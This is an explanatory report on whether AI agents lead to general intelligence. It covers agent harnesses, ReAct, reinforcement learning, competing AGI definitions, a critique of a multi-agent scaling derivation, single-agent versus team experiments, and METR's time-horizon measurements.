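# AI agents as a route to general intelligence: the arguments, the forecasts and the evidence

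## What is an AI agent, and what would count as general intelligence?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until a task is done. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and waits for the next one, an agent may take hundreds of steps before it reports back, such as searching the web, editing files, running programs and filling in forms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some researchers and companies believe that agents are the path to AGI, and in September 2026 some said that AGI had already arrived. Whether such claims are true depends partly on what agents can do and partly on how AGI is defined, and definitions differ a good deal.

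### The agent loop

Suppose a user gives a model the goal of booking a table for four on Friday at about seven, near the office, at a restaurant with vegetarian food. The model first writes a short plan to find nearby restaurants, check their menus and reserve a table. Then it makes a tool call. A language model produces only text, so a tool call is text in a fixed format that names an operation (here, a restaurant search) and its inputs (the place, the date and the number of guests). A program around the model reads that text, runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, which is the running record the model works from. These results are called the observation. The best-rated restaurant has no table until nine, so the model revises its plan, tries the next one on the list, finds a table at 7.15 and sends the reservation. When the confirmation arrives, it messages the user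 and stops.

The program around the model is called the harness. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), it sets, at a minimum, the model's standing instructions, the actions available to it, the format in which it receives results, what happens when the context fills up, and when to stop. Without a booking tool, for example, the model could recommend a restaurant but not reserve a table, and without a stopping rule it might keep searching for hours. Larger harnesses also retry failed steps, cap spending and save checkpoints so that an interrupted task can resume.

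Memory carries information from one task to another. The context normally lasts only as long as the task. A harness with a memory store, however, can keep a note from March that one of the four guests has a nut allergy and put it back into the context on Friday. Zhu and Cai warn against treating different kinds of memory as the same, since an agent may keep a record of past conversations without learning a new skill from them.

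Permissions determine which actions the harness will carry out and which need a person's approval. An agent might be allowed to read the user's calendar and reserve a table, but have to ask before it pays a £40 deposit. Permissions don't make the model more capable, and a model of any ability can have broad permissions or none.

All this makes it hard to say how capable a model is on its own. Zhu and Cai point to SWE-agent, an early coding agent. Its designers gave the model special commands for finding, editing and testing code, and found that the choice of commands materially changed the agent's results. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and because a bare model's score would not show how the deployed product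 performs. The paper concedes that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### From prompting to training

The loop took its familiar form in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, without changing those parameters. The prompt contained a few worked examples in which a person had written out thoughts, actions and observations in turn, and the model continued the pattern. An ordinary agent picks each action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is everything that language can express. An action from L is a thought. It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but it joins the context and so affects the next choice. For factual questions, the model had three simple outside actions: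 search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

The results were mixed. On Fever, a test of fact-checking, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning alone and 58.9% for actions alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia passages, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. The gains were much larger against systems trained on thousands of tasks, which ReAct beat by 34 percentage points in a text game about household chores and by 10 in a simulated web shop. The model often got stuck repeating an earlier thought and action.

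A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributes the gains to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, and finds that alternating thought and action contributed little. Even swapping in synonyms affected performance. If that is right, the gains came more from the model copying a template in the prompt than from an ability to plan.

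Developers also had practical reasons to move beyond prompting, which was slow and expensive and often failed on long tasks (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*). From 2023 researchers increasingly trained models on recorded examples of correct tool use. This made tool calls faster and more reliable, but a model that has only imitated good runs has little to guide it when a run goes wrong. Good recordings are also scarce. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that writing out every search and decision behind a research report costs too much to do at scale.

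Reinforcement learning doesn't need such recordings. The model attempts a task many times, a test scores each outcome, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In one widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets credit based on how far its score is above or below the group's average. If three of eight attempts at the restaurant booking end in a valid reservation, training reinforces the choices in those three. This includes any useful habit they share, such as checking opening hours before reading menus, even if nobody wrote that habit down or thought of it beforehand.

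Planning and tool use became part of the model this way. In Sang and colleagues' notation, the older agent's action is f(π), where π is the model's policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action, and f is a script or prompt that people wrote around it. In the newer design, the agent's policy is the model's policy. The older agent searches first because its script or examples put searching first, whereas the newer one searches because searching at that point tended to lead to success in training. Sang and colleagues credit OpenAI's o1 with bringing planning into the model this way, and o3 with doing the same for the choice of when to use a tool. DeepSeek's R1 showed that rewards for the final outcome could be enough, with far less need for people to correct each step. Memory has only partly moved into the model, and the harness still runs the tools and enforces the permissions.

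The method depends on having a score. It is easy to check whether a reservation exists or code passes its tests, but no quick test measures the insight in a market analysis. Sang and colleagues also warn that rewarding only outcomes can reinforce false connections that happened to lead to a right answer. Long tasks add another difficulty, because a single score at the end of a hundred steps does not show which steps contributed to it.

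### One agent or several

Authors use "agentic AI" in two senses. Sang and colleagues mean a single model that plans, uses tools and remembers, and they treat collaboration between agents as a further ability it may acquire. Other writers reserve the term for systems of several cooperating agents. To book the dinner, such a system might use one agent to search, another to read menus and a third to deal with the restaurant, each with its own loop and context.

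Dividing work among agents lets each one specialise, but it uses more computation. Zhu and Cai note that the agents' failures can also be correlated, so several may miss the same error. They cite experiments in which debating agents gradually drifted away from the problem, and comparisons at equal computing power which suggest that some of the reported gains came from extra computation. A team's good result is therefore weak evidence that teamwork produced it, unless a single agent was tested with the same amount of computation.

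### Definitions of general intelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Most definitions since then are based on success at goals, efficiency in learning, or useful work.

Legg went on to help formalise the idea of success at goals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence is then

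Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore weigh most, but every environment counts. Legg and Hutter illustrate the point with chess. If someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. The sum is infinite and no program can compute K in general, so the formula serves as an ideal. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accordingly calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

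In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by achievement at all. Playing chess well is evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, who must have learned the game, but not in a program, whose developers can reach almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking account of what a system started with, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles that assume only knowledge people may be born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. Legg and Hutter's formula also favours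 fast learning, but it fully counts reward that an agent obtains through built-in knowledge, which Chollet's measure discounts.

The economic definition comes from industry. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to what governments and employers care about, and some expert surveys use similar definitions. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, raises two objections. First, some abilities that belong to intelligence have no clear market value. Second, the definition seems to require that companies actually put the system to work. A law or a labour agreement could then postpone AGI without any change in the technology. OpenAI now relies less on the term AGI. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes the company's new statement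 of principles, from April 2026, which focuses more on present-day questions of power.

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems on a grid instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. One axis is performance, measured against adults who have the relevant skill: an "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The other axis is breadth, narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated Superhuman and narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 is rated Emerging and general. In their view, Competent AGI, which no public system had reached when the framework appeared, best matches most earlier ideas of AGI. Its tasks include learning new skills and recognising when to ask for help. They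 rate autonomy on a separate scale, because a company could build an AGI and choose to use it only as a consultant. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, requires autonomy.

The grid does not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. Burnell and colleagues try to fill part of that gap with a list of ten faculties, including memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They propose to compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, one faculty at a time. This produces a profile that shows poor learning even when a system's reasoning is excellent.

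A hypothetical office agent shows how much the definitions can differ. It has practised bookkeeping, contract drafting, programming and several hundred other occupations over hundreds of millions of scored attempts, and it now does most paid work better and with less supervision than people do. It therefore meets OpenAI's definition. But it needs a hundred thousand hands to learn an unfamiliar card game that a person learns in ten. On Chollet's definition it has enormous skill and little intelligence, and that would remain true if its developers trained it on the card game too. Legg and Hutter's formula would probably give it a modest score, since few simple environments resemble an office. On DeepMind's grid it would rank high for performance, but its slow learning would count against calling it general.

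Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on real systems, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. He tested the claim that these systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on learning efficiency or on a full range of human mental abilities, and it could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers broadly. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the systems are now old, so the exercise is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. It does show that people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

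### Agents as the destination and agents as the builders

Saying that agents will lead to AGI can mean two things. The destination claim is that agents will themselves eventually become AGI as their models, memory and harnesses improve. The builder claim is that agents will do much of the research that produces AGI, whatever form AGI takes.

Either claim could be true without the other. The office agent fails Chollet's test, but if its occupations include AI research, it could still write the code and run the experiments that lead to a system that learns efficiently, perhaps one with a quite different design. Chollet distinguishes the intelligence of the researchers who create a chess program from the program they create, and under the builder claim, agents would do some of the researchers' work. Human engineers might also gradually make agents general with little help from the agents.

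The two claims need different evidence. A jump in coding scores supports the builder claim fairly directly if coding is what holds AI research back, but it is weak evidence that agents are becoming general. Uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a team's work, is a better measure for the builder claim. An inability to learn from experience would be a serious problem for the destination claim, but a less serious one for the builder claim, because a laboratory can keep using agents that it retrains every few months.

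## Why do some researchers expect agents to lead to general intelligence?

Researchers who expect agents to lead to AGI generally give one or more of four reasons. Agents can learn from the results of their own actions, so they may learn things that no person has written down. They can do longer and longer tasks, and jobs consist of tasks. They can divide work among specialists, which may achieve more than a single large model could. And they may take over AI research and discover whatever AGI still requires. This last reason supports the builder claim, and the others support the destination claim.

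### Learning from action

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that agents that learn mainly from experience will surpass people in many fields. A model that learns from human text learns to imitate people. This can make it competent at many things, but Silver and Sutton doubt that it can go far beyond what people already know. They also think that developers have used up most of the best text on mathematics, programming and science. An agent produces new data whenever it acts, and the data improve as the agent does. The results of its actions also show whether it was right, even where human experts were wrong.

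They illustrate this with the history of physics. A model that imitated the best thinkers of a thousand years ago would have explained physical events in religious terms, and one that imitated those of three hundred years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get from one theory to the next, people had to make predictions, run experiments and change their minds. A more recent example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

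The weakest premise is that experience comes with a usable score. AlphaProof had one, because a proof checker reliably accepts or rejects a proof. For other goals, Silver and Sutton suggest using measurements from the world, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for an agent that gives fitness advice, and letting the user's feedback determine which measurements count. But a measurement can improve without bringing the goal closer, as when a user walks more but eats worse. Many results also arrive slowly. An agent that teaches French may wait a year for one exam result. Agents also can't run a hundred million drug trials, though they can attempt that many proofs. The argument is therefore strong for checkable tasks but much less certain for others.

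### Tasks of any length

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defining general intelligence by time. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions and give quick opinions better than experts do in a minute, and a one-month AGI would have to carry out projects. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at nearly everything, because people handle longer projects by dividing them into shorter parts.

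Some researchers expect agents to lead to general intelligence because the tasks that agents can complete have been getting longer for years. They reason that jobs consist of tasks, each of which takes a skilled person a limited time. If the trend continues, agents will eventually complete tasks as long as any that jobs require, and so be able to do the jobs. The investment firm Sequoia goes further and regards long-running agents as AGI already.

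However, length may not be what separates a set of tasks from a job, and this is the weakest point in the argument. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, but most measurements of length come from software tasks with clear instructions and a definite end. A manager might take ten minutes to decide whom to promote, drawing on two years of working with the candidates. It is unclear whether that is a ten-minute task or a two-year one. An agent that can write software for a month without help might make this decision badly, either because it never had those two years or because it could not have learned from them. Much of a job also consists of working out which tasks are worth doing, whereas the designers of a benchmark have already chosen its tasks.

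### Automating AI research

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that automating AI research alone would be enough for AI to change the world quickly. AI researchers work largely on computers. They read results, think of ideas, write code and run experiments, and agents are getting better at all of these. Once agents match a company's researchers, the company can run millions of copies of them. Aschenbrenner expects that these copies could then make ten years' worth of progress in algorithms in a year or less. Supporters of this argument don't need to know what today's agents lack, since automated researchers could look for it.

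The weakest premise in this argument is that progress would grow in proportion to the number of researchers. Researchers need computing power for their experiments, and a million of them sharing the chips that a thousand used before would spend much of their time waiting. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this limit but expects automated researchers to plan their experiments better and waste less computing power. The argument may also be circular. If AGI requires good judgement about which ideas deserve a six-month experiment, and agents lack that judgement, they may be unable to do the research that would supply it. How much agents already speed up research is a separate question, and there is now a good deal of evidence on it.

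### A division of labour

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of the argument from specialisation in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "agentic AI" to mean systems of several cooperating agents. They argue that a single model has to compromise between very different tasks, while specialists avoid this compromise and need much less data because each faces a simpler problem. They also argue that a router, which sends each input to a specialist, makes few enough mistakes to preserve this advantage. They conclude that AGI requires a shift from ever larger models to well-designed systems of agents.

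The argument assumes that the inputs of a real task vary in far fewer ways than their descriptions allow. An input described by D numbers is a point in a D-dimensional space. There are K tasks, and the inputs of task k lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, with only d_k dimensions, where d_k is much smaller than D. For example, a 10,000-pixel photograph of a dial with one moving hand is a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. If only the angle of the hand varies, all the photographs lie along a single curve. Each task also has its own function f_k, which assigns the right answer to each input on its surface.

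Liao and colleagues call the cost of compromise the "average trap". Let L_k(θ) be a model's loss, or average error, on task k when its parameters have the values θ, and let α_k be the share of inputs that come from task k. A specialist can use the parameters θ_k* that minimise L_k. A single model has to use the parameters θ* that minimise the weighted sum Σ α_k L_k(θ). Near its lowest point, each loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, and a matrix H_k describes how steep the bowl is in each direction. The single model's loss is then approximately

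Σ α_k L_k(θ_k*) + ½ Σ α_k ‖θ* − θ_k*‖²,

where H_k weights the distances in the second sum. The first sum is the loss that the specialists would have. The second is the penalty for compromising, and it disappears only if all the tasks have the same best parameters.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and two equally common tasks have bowl-shaped loss curves, one lowest at 0 and the other at 1. If the curves are equally steep, training sets the parameter to 0.5. If the second curve is nine times as steep, training sets it to 0.9, and the first task's extra loss is nine times the second's. Liao and colleagues expect the penalty to be small for closely related tasks and to grow as a model takes on the variety of tasks that AGI requires.

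The next step compares how quickly errors fall as the number of training samples, N, increases. Liao and colleagues assume that a single model has to learn a function over the whole D-dimensional space. Placing a sample within distance r of every point in that space takes about r^(−D) samples, so with N samples the nearest one is about N^(−1/D) away. If the function changes at a limited rate, the error shrinks in proportion:

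E_one ≈ N^(−1/D).

Each of the K specialists gets N/K samples and has to learn only over its own surface. If d is the highest dimension of any of the surfaces, a specialist's error is about (N/K)^(−1/d). Liao and colleagues add up the K errors and drop a small factor, which leaves

E_specialists ≈ K · N^(−1/d).

Dividing the second error by the first gives K · N^(1/D − 1/d). The exponent is negative because d is smaller than D, so the specialists must have the lower error once there are enough samples.

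Routing mistakes reduce the advantage. The expected loss is the probability that the router picks the wrong specialist, multiplied by the harm this does. For a neural-network router trained on M examples to choose among K specialists, the probability grows roughly as √(K/M). With 10,000 examples, it is about 3% for ten specialists and 32% for a thousand, ignoring constant factors. A router that uses decision trees does better with many specialists, because its error grows only with the logarithm of K. The harm from each mistake also rises with K, as 1 − 1/√K, because narrower specialists know less about each other's work. Liao and colleagues infer that the best number of specialists lies between very few and very many.

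Finally, Liao and colleagues extend the result from routed specialists to graphs of agents that pass work to one another. An agent's weight in the graph, ω, measures how strongly the final loss responds to a change in that agent's output. They calculate it by multiplying the sensitivities of the connections along each path from the agent to the end result, then adding up the paths. The sum of all the weights is C(G), and the system's error is about C(G) · (N/K)^(−1/d). In a chain of ten agents where every connection makes errors 1.5 times as large, a mistake by the first agent is about 38 times as large by the end. If every connection halves errors instead, the mistake shrinks to 1/512 of its original size. They therefore recommend putting critics after long chains, and votes or checks before critical decisions.

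### Problems with the derivation

Whether the specialists make less error than the single model depends heavily on the details. With ten specialists, a space of 100 dimensions, surfaces of 10 dimensions and a million samples, the ratio K · N^(1/D − 1/d) is about 2.9, so the specialists make nearly three times as much error. They make less error only above about 10^11 samples.

This result comes from a mistake that weakens Liao and colleagues' own case. In the average trap they weight each task by how often it occurs, but here they add up the specialists' errors without weights, as if every input belonged to all ten tasks. If the tasks are equally common and the errors are averaged, the factor K disappears. The specialists' error in the example is then about 0.32, well below the single model's 0.87.

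The claim that the specialists' error falls "exponentially" faster as data increase is wrong in either case, because both errors fall as powers of N and so does their ratio. The amount of data needed to reach a given error does grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. To reach an error of 0.5, the published formulas require about 10^30 samples for the single model and 10^13 for the specialists. That enormous difference may be what Liao and colleagues have in mind. In the abstract on the conference's website, they claim only that agentic AI is "superior".

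Liao and colleagues' case for an ideal number of specialists, K, has a similar problem. They combine a routing cost that rises with K and an error term, K · C/N^(1/d), which they label as decreasing with K but which increases as written. Both terms are therefore smallest with a single agent. The error term could fall if dividing the work more finely produced tasks with fewer dimensions, and so a lower d. This is plausible, but the derivation doesn't include it. They also consider tasks that overlap, and state that the system reduces to a single model when the overlap is complete. But their formula for that case has the specialists needing K^d times as much data, or ten billion times as much in the example. Separate specialists cannot learn from each other's samples, and the theory leaves out this benefit of training one model on everything.

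The most important assumption is that a single model cannot take advantage of the surfaces, but results in statistics suggest that it can. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Samory Kpotufe, 2011) studies a method that predicts the answer for a new input by averaging the answers for the most similar known inputs. Its error depends on the dimension of the data near the new input, even if that dimension varies from place to place and is not given to the method. In the dial example, the photographs most similar to a new photograph of a dial are other photographs of dials, so the method doesn't need examples that cover the other 9,999 dimensions. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ryumei Nakada and Masaaki Imaizumi, 2020) proves a comparable result for deep neural networks. If one network can learn at the rate (N/K)^(−1/d)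 on every surface, it matches the specialists and needs no router.

These theorems don't prove that a language model trained in the usual way will reach this rate, but they remove the reason for assuming that it must learn at the rate N^(−1/D). Liao and colleagues' own formula for the error of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, uses the intrinsic dimension of the task, but they switch to D when they apply it to the single model.

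A related weakness of the average trap is that it assumes each task has one best parameter setting nearby. A very large network usually has many equally good settings for each task, and some of them may suit every task. The comparison of error rates also assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data exactly. Such a model has no training loss on any task, so its fit involves no compromise between tasks. Tasks would still conflict if the same input required different answers for different tasks, but a router that receives only the input could not tell those tasks apart either.

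Even if specialisation is useful, it may not require agents. In a mixture-of-experts model, a common design for large language models, a learned router activates different parts of one network for different inputs. Liao and colleagues agree that their analysis of routing covers this design, but reply that agents can also use tools, reason over many steps and be connected in any kind of graph. These differences are real, but the large saving in data came from routing, which a single model can already do.

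### One agent against several

Experiments on multi-agent systems rarely test the theory exactly as Liao and colleagues state it, because the agents are usually copies of one general model with different instructions rather than separately trained specialists. The experiments do show whether dividing work between agents helps in the kind of system people build today.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons of single agents with teams of agents, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The researchers gave every system the same prompts and tools and matched the amount of computation. They tested four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents under an orchestrator that assigned and checked their work, agents that debated, and a mixture of the last two. On average across six benchmarks, the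 teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent.

Results varied widely around that average. On a benchmark of financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% and a team with an orchestrator 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, where agents have to make objects in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8%, the best kind of team 34.6%, and the worst 17.0%. The records of the runs suggest that the difference depended on whether the work could be usefully divided. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. The teams split this work between a researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, although only the crafter was necessary. Communication also added many turns to each task. A single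 agent took about 7, a team with an orchestrator 28 and a mixed team 44.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. They offer this as a practical rule, but the evidence for it is limited because the statistical effect behind the threshold is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

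In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service, using about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator, an agent that read and changed the database, and an adviser on company policy. In the 13 combinations of model and business where the team ran without basic technical faults, it did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. In the two combinations where the rule most clearly predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower. With its usage limit removed, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

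Extra computation explains many of the reported successes of agent teams. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required connecting several facts. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every token limit except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too low for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a debating team and 37.6% for a chain of agents.

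Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that members of a team write from C. By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages can therefore lose information about the answer but cannot add any. In the restaurant example, an agent that reads twelve menus and passes on a two-line summary may fail to mention the nuts in a sauce. A single agent that read the menus would still have that detail in its context.

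This need not contradict Liao and colleagues. Tran and Kiela consider what happens to information when a given model divides up its work, while Liao and colleagues consider how much data is needed to train the models. Both theories describe ideal cases. Tran and Kiela's inequality guarantees a single agent an advantage only if it uses its context perfectly. Real models often overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, so a team that filters the material could do better. This may matter most on long tasks, which the experiments mostly did not include.

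Researchers also often compare a team's answer with a single attempt by one agent. A fairer comparison uses self-consistency, in which one model answers several times and the most common answer is taken. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example from earlier work on debate. A single attempt scored 67.0% on average, and debate among five agents scored 71.5%. But a vote on the five agents' answers before the debate scored 74.7%, so the improvement over a single attempt came from having five answers, and the debate lowered the score.

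Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then audited nine studies with 516 team configurations. In 74% of comparisons, teams did no better than a single-agent system that used repeated sampling or matched resources. Teams were 4.2 percentage points behind on average, but only 1.2 points behind in the comparisons that matched resources. The audit includes data from Kim and colleagues and from Tran and Kiela, so it is not independent of the experiments above. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the 74% is not an estimate for the whole field.

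A team has more to offer when its members know different things, but agents that can communicate do not always share what matters. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each of five agents only part of the evidence about four candidates. The shared evidence favoured the wrong candidate, so the agents had to pool their private evidence to find the right one. After a debate they chose correctly 18% of the time, less often than random guessing would. The same model chose correctly 92.5% of the time when it saw all the evidence. All five agents mentioned everything they knew in only 6% of cases. The model was small and old (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters), and a better one might share information more reliably.

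### Are the connections to blame?

Liao and colleagues accept that multi-agent systems often fail, which they blame on badly designed connections between the agents. An unreliable agent in the wrong place can spread errors to every agent that depends on it. In their view, most current frameworks are fixed pipelines that people designed by intuition and do not count as true agentic AI.

There is good evidence that the design of a multi-agent system affects how well it performs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results. When they redesigned a system without changing its model, results improved by up to 15.6%. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent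 Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied teams that software had designed automatically. These teams did worse than self-consistency and cost up to ten times as much, but on one dataset, teams designed by experts performed better and cost less than the automatic ones.

Yang and Shi's customer-service team had the kind of fault that Liao and colleagues describe. The orchestrator planned database changes without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, which only another agent had. As a result, the team carried out only about a quarter of its orders exactly as written. In a small trial, showing the descriptions to the orchestrator raised this to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against this team than against teams in general.

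However, evidence that a good team of agents beats a bad one does not show that it beats a single agent with the same resources. Liao and colleagues cite Anthropic's research system, in which several agents search at the same time, as proof of what good design can do. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's observation that much of that system's improvement came from using more computation.

The reply is also hard to test. If people call connections bad only after a team has failed, no experiment could count against the theory. Liao and colleagues' condition for success, that C(G) be finite, helps little because any finite graph whose connections have finite sensitivities meets it. A real test would estimate C(G) for several teams in advance and predict which of them will beat one agent at equal cost. Liao and colleagues report no such calculation for an existing system. Kim and colleagues come closer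 with a statistical model that uses measured features of teams and tasks. It picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the configurations they had held back, but these came from benchmarks also used to fit the model. Its predictions of success rates were much less reliable for new benchmarks.

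## How fast are agents taking on longer tasks?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group, measures agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time skilled people need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best agents' horizon rose from about 4 minutes in early 2023 to at least 16 hours in May 2026. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 and has recently been doubling about twice as fast. However, most of the tasks involve software and have results that a program can check, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of work.

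### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete it as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They have about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours.

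The shortest tasks take seconds. One of the longest, which Gary Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write code that processes payments arriving from different time zones in different currencies and avoids duplicates. Its instructions are 3,000 words long, and people took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

METR then runs each agent on the same tasks, normally six times per task, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

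log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t),

where p is the agent's probability of success on a task that takes people time t. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − log 4)/β), which is always shorter.

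Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had horizons of about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. With t in hours, those figures imply that α is about 2.34 and β about 0.59, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a little under half. The curve predicts success on 91% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 64% at eight-hour tasks and 36% at 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code correctly on the first try. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

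### The record since 2019

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In the latest version of the paper, OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of about 110 minutes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The time horizon's doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, or about six and a half months. Its doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones. That 20-day gap is small compared with the speed-up since 2024. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold in a year, while doubling every 109 days means growing about tenfold.

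Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several well-known models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

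The horizon grew 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half months. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme slopes, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours.

In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned at the time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

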